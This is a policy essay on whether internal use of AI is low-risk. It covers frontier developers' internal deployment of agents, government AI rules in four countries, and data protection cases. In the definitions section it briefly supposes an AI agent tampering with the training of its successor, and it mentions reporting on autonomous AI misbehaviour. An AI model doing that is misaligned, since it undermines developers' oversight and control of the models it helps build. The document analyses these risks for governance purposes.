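# Is internal use of AI really the low-risk case?

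## What "internal use" means and why it is thought safe

Organisations can offer artificial intelligence (AI) to other people, as a product or a public service, or use it among their own staff and inside their own computer systems. The second is internal use, and lawmakers, privacy regulators and government offices often treat it as safer and attach fewer duties to it. The term covers a wide range of uses, and two cases from 2026 sit near opposite ends of that range.

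Civil servants in the UK can use Minute, a tool from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), to write up meetings. They sign in with a work email address, record the meeting or upload a file, and receive a draft summary in the format their office requires. They then read the draft, correct errors such as misheard names, and file it. DSIT describes the tool as suitable for material up to "OFFICIAL SENSITIVE", the marking for the more sensitive part of routine government business. DSIT's *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries* reports that in early tests in central government, Minute saved an hour of writing-up for each hour-long meeting.

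Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses them to help build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. A routine upgrade once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, the computing runs in which a model learns from data. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and the company estimates that it would normally have taken two to three days. By August, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, up from none in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next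 version* (2026). "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. That month, about 30,000 agents, AI systems that carry out long series of actions on their own, were doing research and engineering work at the company.

Members of the public don't log in to Minute or to the agents on Anthropic's cluster, so both would be classed as "internal use only".

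### The terms

Internal use is any use of AI by an organisation's own staff or systems, whoever built the AI. For example, a council in DSIT's pilot of Minute, which covers 22 local authorities, is internally using a tool that someone else built. Internal deployment is the narrower case in which an organisation develops an AI system and uses it only within the organisation. External deployment means making a model or system available to customers or the public. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one.

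Internal deployment is a term from the literature on frontier developers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses almost the same wording but adds that deployment begins once the system is doing useful work, so a tool still under construction does not count. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that a system may stay internal only until its release or for its whole life. It also notes that some researchers write "internal use" when they mean internal deployment, which can confuse people reading several papers on the subject.

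Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drop the word "exclusively" and define internal deployment by the model's task. They count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work for its developer, meaning work that materially shapes the company's research, development or operational infrastructure, such as machine learning engineering, generating training data or evaluating other models. They argue that a model that writes the training code for its successor raises mostly the same worries whether or not customers can also use it. They prefer to call models that only the developer can access "unreleased". Outsiders struggle to judge what an unreleased model can do, and therefore how much harm someone who stole it could cause. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers'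 Internal AI Model Use*, take a middle position. They count unreleased models, and also released models that staff run with enhanced capabilities, wider access or fewer safety filters.

The disagreement is probably smaller than it looks. Stix and colleagues define deployment for *systems*, which include a model and the prompts and databases around it. Under this definition, a publicly available model with access to its developer's training cluster is part of a different system from the one customers use, and nobody outside the developer can use that system. The task-based test still matters for any rule written in terms of models, because a developer could avoid the rule by releasing the model and continuing the same internal use.

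The debate about frontier models is mostly about misuse and misalignment. Misuse is when a person uses a model to do harm, such as an employee having a company model plan a cyberattack. Misalignment is when a model pursues ends that its developer did not intend, such as an agent tampering with the training of the next model. Delaney and colleagues organise their reporting scheme around roughly these two, which they call "insider threats" and "autonomous AI misbehavior". They leave out ordinary failures, such as faulty code from a model that was not capable enough for the task, although these make up most of the risk from a tool that drafts minutes.

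### Five senses of "internal"

Whether a system is internal depends on which of five questions one asks about it.

In the everyday sense, whether use is internal depends on who operates the system. Minute's sign-in page reflects this sense, as do Kwon and Casper when they describe the users of internally deployed systems as "employees rather than anonymous actors".

An agency can build, host and staff a chatbot whose answers the public reads. In Western Australia, guidance from the WA Government (2025) on generative AI tools "developed for internal use" includes a health department's chatbot for questions from the public about a disease outbreak. The guidance rates it "a high level of risk", with particular concern for what people type in and what the chatbot answers. The word "internal" easily shifts in meaning, and here it seems to describe where the agency builds the tool rather than who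 sees the output.

*Whom does the output affect?* An affected person is someone whose rights, interests or safety an AI output affects, whether or not they see it. Even Minute's output can affect members of the public. DSIT presents the tool as useful for interviews and appointments too, and an appointment summary may concern someone who never reads it.

Security and privacy officers tend to use "internal" to mean that data stays inside the organisation. The Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* says that staff who use a public chatbot may be sharing everything they type with its provider. The boundary is easy to miss, because Microsoft 365 Copilot is an enterprise product that some agencies use, while Microsoft Copilot is a public website. The New Zealand government's *Managing the risks of GenAI to the public service* (2023) drew the line at the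 agency's network, and advised more firmly against putting personal information into tools outside it than into tools inside it.

In product law, the first question is whether anything is put on the market. The European Union's AI Act shows that one law can combine several senses of "internal use". On Pistillo's reading, the article that sets the Act's scope applies to companies that place an AI system on the market, companies that put one into service for their "own use" in the Union, and some companies whose system produces output that people use in the Union. These clauses depend on sale, on who operates the system and on where its output is used. Pistillo considers it an open question whether together they cover internal deployment.

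### Four examples

The five questions agree with one another in easy cases and come apart in harder ones.

| System | Who operates it | Who sees the output | Whom it affects | Does data leave? | Is anything put on the market? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT help-desk chatbot | Staff | The employee who asked | The same employee | Only if an outside supplier hosts it | No |
| CV screening of staff | Human resources | Human resources and managers | Employees, who may never see their ranking | Only if an outside supplier hosts it | No |
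| Fraud score for officers | Fraud officers | Fraud officers | Claimants outside the agency | Only if an outside supplier hosts it | No |
| Agent that launches training runs | Engineers, or other agents | Engineers, or only other software | The developer at first, then anyone the new model reaches | Not by design | Not the agent, but perhaps the model it helps to train |

The help-desk chatbot is internal in nearly every sense. *Introducing Ask DBT* (Revell, 2026) describes a similar tool that helps staff at the UK's Department for Business and Trade find policies and how-to pages on their intranet. If it gives the wrong page for booking leave, the person who asked finds out and asks again.

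CV screening is harder to classify as internal or external use. Suppose an employer uses it to rank its own staff for promotion or redundancy. Everyone involved is on the payroll, so the affected people are insiders in a sense, but they neither run the system nor see its output, and they have much more at stake than the operator does. If the employer uses the same software to screen outside applicants, the same people still run it and read its output, but the people it affects are now outside the organisation.

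None of the people affected by the fraud score see it. A claimant with a high score may lose a payment, or wait months for it, without learning that a score existed. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* lists fraud detection as a benefit, but also warns that skewed data can lead to harmful decisions. (The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, advises mostly wealthy member states.) Officers operate the system, only officers look at it, the data can stay on the agency's servers, and nobody sells anything, so the system is internal in every one of the five senses except who is affected.

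The questions "Who sees the output?" and "Whom does it affect?" are hard to answer for the training agent. Kwon and Casper list the ability to launch training runs among the permissions that internal systems can receive but developers never grant externally. The agent's output is partly a change to another model, and whatever reads it next may be software. Whom the agent affects can also change over time. On the day of the run, it affects the company's compute budget. If the company later releases the resulting model, the agent's choices will have helped shape a model the public uses.

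### The low-risk argument

Many people regard internal use as safe. The reasons for this view are scattered across government guidance, company practice and sometimes the work of critics. Combined and stated as strongly as possible, they form an argument with five premises.

1. **Reach:** the effects of an internal system stay inside the organisation.
2. **Users:** the people who can use it are few, known and accountable.
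3. **Human check:** a person stands between the system's output and any effect in the world.
4. **Incentive:** the organisation pays for its own errors, so it has good reason to prevent them.
5. **Reversibility:** the organisation can undo a mistake before it spreads.

Internal use is thought safer partly because mistakes reach fewer people. A chatbot on a public website can give the same wrong answer to a hundred thousand people before anyone notices, while the help-desk version misleads colleagues one at a time, and they can compare notes. Stix and colleagues want much closer governance of internal deployment at frontier developers, but they accept that small, specialised systems are in most cases less likely to pose severe risks when an organisation runs them internally, because these systems have limited abilities and narrow uses.

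The case for trusting insiders is that their employer knows who they are. An employee has a contract, a manager, a login that records their activity, and in government often a security clearance. The UK government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* makes users responsible for what they do with these tools, a rule that works only if the employer can identify them. A public service has to assume that some of its account holders are hostile, so developers protect public models with refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits. According to Kwon and Casper, companies accept weaker safeguards on internal systems in return for better performance partly because they know who the users are.

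The same guidance also requires civil servants to check what generative AI produces. Software can make this easier, and the UK government has promoted Minute partly because it lets staff adjust and correct summaries. Anthropic reports that its engineers direct and review the code Claude writes. If the review is real, the output is more like a junior colleague's draft than a decision, and a competent person would have to miss an AI error before it could cause problems.

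The incentive premise is ordinary economics. A firm that sells a faulty product shifts part of the cost onto its customers, and much of product regulation exists to shift it back. When a firm uses a faulty tool internally, it bears the cost itself. When the upgrade crashed those training jobs, Anthropic lost the computing time and was delayed, and no inspector had to order it to look for the cause. On this view, the law does not need to require a firm to take care not to harm itself.

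Internal use is also thought safe because it is easy to reverse. A draft can still be changed, and an administrator can switch off an internal tool for every user at once. A developer that has kept a model in-house still controls the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and can withdraw it without asking customers. Defenders can also describe the period of internal use as a safety measure in its own right, since it gives developers time to find faults while they are still easy to fix. OpenAI had GPT-4 in internal use and testing for about six months before release. It finished Voice Engine, a voice-generating system, in late 2022 and made it publicly available only in early 2024, using the interval for safety research. Stix and colleagues call that caution commendable.

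Expected harm is the chance that something goes wrong multiplied by the damage when it does. In this argument, known users and human review lower the chance, limited reach and easy reversal limit the damage, and incentive leads the organisation to maintain those four conditions. Because the argument is cumulative, someone who thinks a tired reviewer will approve a bad summary can still hold that the summary would reach only one team, which would correct it the next week. To overturn the conclusion for a given system, a critic has to show that several premises fail together, or that one fails so badly that the others cannot compensate.

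These premises also rely on different senses of "internal". The reach and incentive premises hold only if the people affected are inside the organisation, since otherwise it does not bear the consequences of its errors. The users premise concerns only the people who operate the tool. The human-check premise depends on who sees the output and when, and the reversibility premise requires that no data or product has left the organisation. The help-desk chatbot meets all of these conditions, which may be why people so readily think of it as the typical internal tool.

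### The case for proportionality

Another argument for lighter rules on internal use doesn't depend on the five premises holding everywhere. Following rules takes effort, and most office uses of AI are trivial. Suppose a risk assessment takes an official one forty-hour week. DSIT's early tests found that Minute saved an hour per meeting, so a team would have to use it for forty meetings to make up that time. The assessment is easily worth doing for a tool that a whole ministry will use, but never for a script that tidies one spreadsheet. An official who must fill in the form for such a script anyway will either abandon the script or stop taking the form seriously.

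The OECD also thinks the risk of inaction may outweigh the risks of adoption, eolas Magazine reports, because governments that delay miss opportunities and fall further behind the private sector. It recommends that governments begin with high-benefit, low-risk uses and build up "an initial level of maturity", according to Global Government Forum's *OECD urges governments to take ‘high-benefit, low-risk’ approach to AI* (2025). Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance* describes a similar approach, in which the department limits its own use of AI to low-risk cases. However, the 200 government uses covered in the OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* are mostly in public-facing services and internal operations, and the OECD holds that every one of them can pose risks if the system is not trustworthy.

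People who want more oversight of frontier developers also accept that it should be proportionate. Stix and colleagues confine their proposals to highly advanced systems with broad capabilities, partly to avoid unduly hindering innovation. Delaney and colleagues would generally let a developer limit its risk report to its most capable or most dangerous internal model.

A proportionate rule needs a way to tell trivial uses from serious ones that takes less work than the assessment it spares. It takes a few seconds to check whether the public uses a system, but working out whom its output could harm, and how badly, may require the assessment that the rule-maker hoped to avoid. This partly explains why rule-makers use the word "internal" even though their concern is risk.

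## Government AI policies: exempting tools the public does not meet

A rule on government use of AI can exempt minor tools by audience, if the public neither uses the tool nor sees its output, or by effect, if the output makes no real difference to anyone's rights, benefits or safety. Audience is quicker to check, but only the effect test keeps a tool such as the fraud score for officers under the rule. Canada, the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia now rely mostly on effect, though their thresholds differ. Canada first exempted tools by audience, and its officials recorded why they dropped that approach.

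### Canada drops its limit to external services

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has been in force for federal departments since 2019. It covers software that makes administrative decisions, or helps officials make them. These are decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a permit. Before using such software, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels. Higher levels bring more duties, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. The level depends partly on how hard the effects are to undo, so reversibility affects how strict the rules are but not whether they apply.

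At first, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) applied "only to systems that provide external services", such as passports and employment insurance. It placed no duties on a department that used software to choose among its own employees, however much the choice mattered to them.

This gap became hard to defend after the press reported that automated systems had shortlisted candidates from behavioural assessments and matched them with vacancies during a campaign to diversify the senior ranks of the public service. In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a staff report for consultation, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies called the directive's limit to external services a key problem. They argued that decisions about hiring and pay have enough legal significance to count as administrative decisions. They also doubted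 that a human decision-maker would remove the risk, because people tend to treat a computer's output as objective (automation bias). Services that one department provides to another, such as email and data centres, would still mostly stay outside the directive, since they rarely concern an individual employee's rights.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation deck, *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2022), first proposed adding two words so that the directive would cover "external or internal services". The amendment that took effect on 25 April 2023 dropped the distinction instead. The secretariat's amended *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any software a department uses to reach "an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client". The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023)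 gave hiring, performance management and security screening as examples of newly covered areas. Departments had until April 2024 to bring existing systems into line.

The current test is broad. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is in scope if it contributes to an administrative decision at any point, even if an officer reviews its output and makes the final decision. Showing the officer a score or a summary is enough, and the decision may concern a federal employee. Examples in scope include résumé screening, estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent, and sorting applications by complexity using machine-defined criteria. Spam filters, drafting, checks for blank fields, and sorting applications by criteria fixed in legislation, such as age or province, are out of scope. Both kinds of sorting do the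 same office task, but only sorting by complexity requires a judgement about the applicant.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making exempts systems used solely for research and experimentation, so that it does not burden researchers. The exemption ends once results feed into decisions about real clients, which can happen even in a small pilot. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed writing the research exemption into the directive. Some institutions are outside the directive altogether, including the Canada Revenue Agency and the armed forces. A fraud score used by the tax agency could therefore fall outside the directive, even though the same score would be covered at another department.

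Canada also publishes a register of federal AI systems, which shows how many systems an exemption for internal tools can cover. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries in the first version and found that departments had deployed 86% of the systems, about 350, internally. Most of these probably involve no administrative decision, but it is hard to tell from the register which ones do. Das and colleagues found that entries describe what the technology can do but omit the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that its operators need. The fields they list include a tool's primary users but not the people it affects. A second version is due by the end of 2026, and the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* recorded "substantial progress" in June.

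### Public effect in the United Kingdom

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, mandatory for central government since February 2024, requires departments to publish a record of certain tools but does not control how they use them. The UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers a tool if it either has "a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect" or interacts directly with the public. Unlike Canada's old rule, the policy uses contact with the public to bring tools into scope, and a lack of contact does not by itself exempt them.

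The policy explains the criteria largely through pairs of examples. It covers a chatbot on a government website but not a similar one for internal IT support. It covers facial recognition used to check a passport applicant but not to unlock an official's phone. It does not cover software that turns handwriting into text when a department uses it to digitise an archive, but it does when the department digitises application forms, because poor performance on some people's handwriting could lower their chances. The public sees neither handwriting tool and the software could be identical, so the only difference is what officials do with the text.

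"Significant influence" covers tools that only triage or score within a wider process. It also covers a tool that summarises the public's responses to a consultation, but not officials' use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise their meetings. By the same reasoning, the transcription tool Minute would not be covered when used for a team meeting, but might be if a department used it routinely for interviews with benefit claimants.

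The policy's scope is less clear in two cases. It defines members of the public as "any individuals or groups of individuals", which could include civil servants, but none of its examples involves a decision about staff. A tool that scores the complexity of cases and assigns caseworkers accordingly is covered only if an assessment finds that this could affect decisions, and the department that wants to use the tool will usually make that assessment.

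### "High-impact" AI in the United States

The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, sets stricter duties for federal agencies using what it calls high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect can be on someone's civil rights or privacy, access to jobs or government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, or sensitive government information. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train operators and give affected people a way to get human review. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

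The definition does not depend on whether the public uses the tool, and OMB states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. OMB also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the output is a principal basis for their actions. These uses include risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry, detection of benefit fraud, and decisions about hiring, pay and discipline in the federal workforce. Basic and applied research is exempt unless it aims to produce a particular tool for an agency. Limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them.

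The phrase "a principal basis" makes the US threshold higher than Canada's, where any contribution counts. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, explained how it reads the phrase in hiring. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) encourages agencies to use more AI and accepts that résumé screening is presumed high-impact. In OPM's view, however, an agency can generally rebut the presumption if an official independently reviews the underlying application and decides on that basis. If officials merely ratify what the AI produces, the use remains high-impact. (The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* uses a similar idea in data protection law, treating a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement".)

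OPM's distinction makes sense, but agencies have a strong incentive to misapply it. Suppose a vacancy attracts 500 applicants and each full application takes ten minutes to read. Reading them all takes about 83 hours, while reading a one-minute AI summary of each takes just over eight. Much of the time saved comes from not reading the applications, but reading them is what would take the tool out of the high-impact category. OPM requires agencies to document their reasoning, and its conditions include sampling to check that summaries are accurate, but an auditor may struggle to tell from a signed file whether the official read the application or only the summary.

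A separate rule covers the annual inventories in which agencies list their uses of AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* names 20 everyday uses that agencies may report collectively instead of one by one. They include scheduling and transcribing internal meetings, drafting documents, sorting help-desk tickets, generating code and managing cybersecurity controls. Agencies must still report any high-impact use individually. The rule matches reporting effort to the stakes more than it exempts tools the public does not see, since the list also includes managing social media posts. OMB also bars agencies from withholding a use from their public inventories merely because it "is not public-facing".

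Code generation and cybersecurity do not fit well among the everyday uses. Although both are routine in most offices and outsiders don't normally see them, a flaw in the code behind a payment system can affect everyone who relies on it. The high-impact rules can apply only after the agency recognises that possibility.

### Australia adds a test for data

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency brought a new version of its policy on government AI into effect on 15 December 2025. A use is in scope if it meets any one of five criteria, which the Digital Transformation Agency sets out in an appendix:

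- its use, misuse or failure could cause "more than insignificant harm" to people, communities, organisations or the environment;
- it will materially influence administrative decisions that affect them;
- the public could interact with it, or feel a significant impact from it, without human review;
- its design involves personal, sensitive or security-classified data;
- the Digital Transformation Agency has directed agencies to treat it as an elevated risk.

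Human review matters only to the third criterion. A department can't take a tool out of scope by adding a reviewer if the tool will still materially influence decisions. The data criterion is the most distinctive because it depends on what goes into a tool. A system that ranks staff for promotion is in scope because it uses their personal data, whatever its effect. This makes classification easier, but it may bring many harmless tools into scope, such as one that sorts a staff directory.

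The policy excludes incidental uses such as grammar checkers. It also excludes early-stage experiments that commit the department to nothing, pose no risk of harm and create no privacy or security problems. It does not apply to the national intelligence agencies or to Defence, though they may adopt parts of it voluntarily.

### The same tools under four tests

The table applies the four tests to several internal tools. Where a government does not list the tool among its examples, the entry is an inference from that government's criteria.

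| Tool | Canada | United Kingdom | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT help-desk chatbot | Out | Out | Not normally high-impact | Out, unless its design involves personal or classified data |
| Software that ranks staff for promotion | In | Unclear | Presumed high-impact if a principal basis for the decision | In |
| Fraud score shown to officers | In | In | Presumed high-impact if a principal basis for what officers do | In |
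| Tool that sorts visa applications by risk | In, unless it only applies criteria fixed in law | In, if the sorting could affect decisions | Presumed high-impact if a principal basis for the decision | In |
| Agent used only for research | Out | Out | Out, unless the research aims to produce a tool for the agency | Out at an early stage, if it risks no harm |

All four governments exempt the help-desk chatbot, but their policies can apply to the fraud score. They differ most on tools that influence a decision without making it. Two British cases show why this difference matters.

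### Two tools that only officials saw

From 2015 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" on visa applications. It rated each one green, amber or red, partly by the applicant's nationality, and the rating affected how closely officials examined the application. Applicants never saw the tool. The Home Office defended it by saying that it only allocated applications to staff, who then decided each case on its merits.

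The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court with the help of Foxglove, a legal campaign group. They argued that the Home Office kept a secret list of suspect nationalities, and that the tool could reinforce its own judgements. If officials examine applicants from one country more harshly, they refuse more of them, and the refusals then count as evidence that applicants from that country are risky. The independent inspector of borders and immigration had warned in 2017 that the tool could end up making decisions in practice. In August 2020 the Home Office suspended it and promised a redesign, so no court ruled on whether allocation was harmless.

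The reach premise clearly fails here, since the output went to officials but affected applicants. The human check also fails, though less obviously. An official made every decision, perhaps conscientiously, but had seen the rating first, and a red label suggests that there is something to find. Even an official immune to that suggestion would find more faults in the files they examined for longer.

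The second tool is a machine-learning model that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses to look for benefit fraud. It flags suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, and staff review the flagged claims. An advance is a loan for people who cannot manage until their first payment, which usually takes about five weeks. In December 2024 *The Guardian* reported on an internal fairness analysis, released under freedom of information law. DWP had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" in whom the model selected, by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department argued that fraudsters could use details of which groups fared worse and did not disclose them, so outsiders could not tell how serious the disparities were. It had not yet analysed several other characteristics, including race and sex. DWP nevertheless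 considered it reasonable and proportionate to keep using the model, partly because a human made the final decision.

That defence is partly right, because a reviewer who clears an honest claimant prevents the worst outcome, a wrongful refusal. But the reviewer cannot prevent the disparity, because it arises before any reviewer opens a file. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 claimants and 200 fraudulent claims. A model flags 1,000 claims from the first group and 500 from the second, and catches every fraud in both. Even if reviewers clear every honest claimant, the model has still put 800 honest people in the first group through an investigation, compared with 300 in the second, when they needed money quickly. A reviewer who sees one claim at a time cannot notice this pattern, so someone has to compare the groups, as DWP eventually did.

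### Was the exemption at fault?

In Canada, the exemption itself was the problem. The directive excluded decisions about federal employees even when a department understood how much those decisions mattered, so only a change to the text could fix it.

The British cases are different because no audience exemption in the transparency standard excluded either tool. The Home Office stopped using the streaming tool before the standard existed, and DWP was using its fraud model before publication became mandatory. The problem was how the departments described the tools. The delay, suspicion and extra scrutiny that come before an official's decision are easy to overlook if a tool is described as only moving files between desks or only suggesting which claims to check. The tool then seems like internal administration, and the official's decision seems like the first event that affects anyone.

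Defenders of the current rules can reply that tests based on effect already cover such tools, and as written they largely do. Canada's in-scope examples include triage by machine-defined criteria and scoring for fraud. The UK counts triage and scoring as possible significant influence. The US presumes that immigration risk assessments and fraud detection are high-impact when they are a principal basis for action, and Australia covers anything that materially influences an administrative decision. The duties do not have to extend to every spreadsheet and help-desk chatbot to cover the two British tools.

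The reply is weaker where the threshold depends on how much a tool influences the final decision. Under the American test, the Home Office could have argued that its ratings were never "a principal basis" for refusing a visa, since officials decided each case on its merits. M-25-21 notes that AI can form part of a high-impact process without meeting the definition. Under the British test, the Home Office could have found that its allocation method did not affect decisions. In both systems the agency is the first to judge whether its own tool meets the threshold, and it saves itself work by deciding that the tool does not. Canada's test leaves less room for this argument because the size of the tool's contribution doesn't matter.

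The effect of being in scope also varies by country. With a British record, visa applicants might have learned that the streaming tool existed without anyone having to sue. But departments may leave out details that would help people game a tool, and DWP gave much the same reason for its silence about the affected groups. Canada's directive would have required bias testing before use, so it is more likely to have exposed the disparities early.

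Tests based on effect have another limit, which matters more for companies that use AI to build AI. Most of these tests apply only to decisions about an identifiable person or business. An agent that writes code or runs experiments makes no such decision, and all four governments would normally exempt it if it were used only for early research. This is sensible for an agency testing a document classifier. But if a lawmaker copied the exemption into a rule for frontier developers, it could exclude the internal use that the developers' critics worry about most. Australia's harm criterion and the American reference to public safety could in principle cover more, because a system can cause serious harm without making a decision about anyone in particular.

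## Data protection law: when personal data stays inside

Data protection law applies to the handling of information about people, whether or not anyone makes a decision about them. It therefore covers many internal systems that the government AI policies exempt. But lawmakers disagree about how much it should matter that the information never leaves the organisation.

On one view, the main danger with personal data is that it will be disclosed. A company that studies data it already holds, on its own servers, reveals nothing to anyone new, so the law can leave it fairly free. The US Supreme Court accepted a version of this in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. For 6,332 of them, it had sent no report to any lender or other business during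 the period at issue. The Court held that these people could not sue for damages over the errors, because an inaccurate internal file had not harmed them.

On the other view, an organisation can also harm people by taking information they gave it for one purpose and using it for another, even if no outsider ever sees it.

The two views give different answers in an ordinary case. Suppose a broadband company uses two million transcripts of customers' chats with support staff to train a model that predicts which customers will leave. Its sales team calls those with high scores to offer a discount. The company built the model itself and asked nobody's permission, and no outsider sees the chats or the scores. One customer, Ana, once wrote in a chat that she might pay late because her husband was in hospital.

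### Exemptions in US state laws

If Ana lives in California, she can ask the company to delete her chats. Under the current California Civil Code § 1798.105, the company can refuse if it reasonably needs them for one of several listed purposes. One is "solely internal uses that are reasonably aligned with the expectations of the consumer", which must also be compatible with the context in which she provided the information.

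The second condition used to belong to a separate exception. The original text, in Cooley's *Title 1.81.5. California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018*, let a business keep data either for internal uses that consumers would expect or for any lawful internal use compatible with the context. A 2020 ballot measure merged the two exceptions, and since January 2023 a business has had to meet both conditions.

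The company could argue that customers expect it to learn from their complaints and to try to keep them. Ana could answer that she mentioned the hospital to get more time to pay, and that a sales forecast has nothing to do with that. Her argument seems stronger under the merged test, though the company would do better if it used the chats only to improve its support. Even if it wins, the exception only allows it to refuse deletion. California separately requires businesses to keep their use of personal data proportionate to the purpose of collection or to a compatible one, and the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) include a section on these restrictions. (The CPPA is the state's privacy regulator.)

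Virginia's exemption is wider. The duties in its privacy act, in the section reproduced in PocketLaw's *Limitations*, do not restrict a company's ability to collect, use or keep data to "conduct internal research to develop, improve, or repair products, services, or technology". Connecticut and Texas have nearly the same wording. The research clause sets no condition about what consumers expect, whereas a neighbouring clause exempts "internal operations" only if consumers would expect or could reasonably anticipate them.

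The broadband company would therefore want to classify its model as research. Training the model on old chats fits that description reasonably well, but phoning customers because of their scores looks more like operations, and the act does not define where research ends. Ana's expectations matter only if the project counts as operations. Other parts of the section require the company to use no more data than it needs, protect that data, and prove that the exemption applies.

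Each chat also involves a support worker, and the company could use the same transcripts to rate its staff. Virginia's act gives that worker no rights over the chats, because it defines a consumer as someone "acting only in an individual or household context", as Usercentrics notes. California's law has covered employees since 2023.

### Need to know: the Privacy Act and DOGE

The Privacy Act of 1974 applies to US federal agencies, so it would not cover the broadband company. It would cover the Social Security Administration if it trained a model on its own support chats and stored them as records about individuals. The act treats showing a record to a colleague as a disclosure, so the agency needs either the person's written consent or an exception. One exception covers agency staff who "have a need for the record in the performance of their duties". The engineers building the model would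 have to show such a need, since working for the agency isn't enough.

In 2025, courts had to apply this exception to staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created by executive order that January. DOGE staff sought access to SSA systems holding named people's bank account numbers, tax information and medical histories. Some career officials resigned, and a new acting head of the agency granted the access. Two unions and a retirees' organisation sued, arguing that giving DOGE staff the records was itself unlawful. At that stage, they did not allege that DOGE had leaked or misused anything.

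Courts at first restricted DOGE's access. In a parallel case about the Treasury, the Education Department and the Office of Personnel Management, a district judge blocked access because the government had not adequately explained why DOGE needed the information for its duties (Fortune, 2025). In April 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit left a similar order protecting SSA data in force. Judge Robert King wrote that the record showed "no need for such access", which went beyond what SSA allowed "all but the few most experienced and trusted" employees (Bloomberg Government, *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions*, 2025). The Supreme Court suspended the SSA order in June. In August a Fourth Circuit panel ruled for the government in the three-agency case, over a dissent in which King called the access "apparently unnecessary" (Education Week, 2025).

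The full Fourth Circuit returned to the SSA case in April 2026, in *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*. The government's main argument, a pure form of the disclosure view, was that SSA employees already see these records, so nobody is injured when different government employees see them. Nine of the fifteen judges disagreed. They gave the example of a psychiatrist who hands a patient's private journal, without permission, to the office janitor, who reads it. The patient has suffered a real injury, they held, even though the journal never left the office. They distinguished *TransUnion* by comparing the access to the old legal wrong of intruding on someone's private affairs, which doesn't require publication. They were deciding only whether the plaintiffs could sue, and for that purpose assumed that the access was unauthorised.

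The plaintiffs still lost the injunction because they had not shown that the harm was irreparable. The lead opinion reasoned that they might later win damages or an order to destroy the data. The court therefore did not decide whether DOGE staff needed the records. Later that month, it declined to rehear the three-agency case (Harrison, 2026, *4th Circ. Won't Rehear Spat Over DOGE's Agency Data Access*).

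An order to destroy data works only if someone knows where all the copies are. The record before the district judge described a DOGE team of eleven people inside the government. After the appeal hearing, the government admitted that DOGE had shared SSA data through an unauthorised outside server. It also admitted that a DOGE employee had signed an agreement to share data with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in certain states, according to Government Executive (2026). The Fourth Circuit called the admissions alarming but could not consider them because they had not been before the district judge. They make the premise that the disclosure could be reversed look much weaker than it did on the original record.

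### The GDPR asks what the data is for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general exemption for internal use. Its definition of processing includes storing, consulting and using personal data, so training a model on such data counts as processing even if nothing leaves the company. The main limit is purpose limitation, which requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not then use it in ways incompatible with them.

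To judge compatibility, the company has to consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the chats, how sensitive they are, how the new use could affect customers, and what safeguards it has. Using the chats to find out why routers keep failing would easily be compatible. Using them to predict departures is further from what Ana wanted when she asked for help, and her chat contains health information. The company could strengthen its case by replacing names with codes and removing passages about illness, but the use might still be incompatible.

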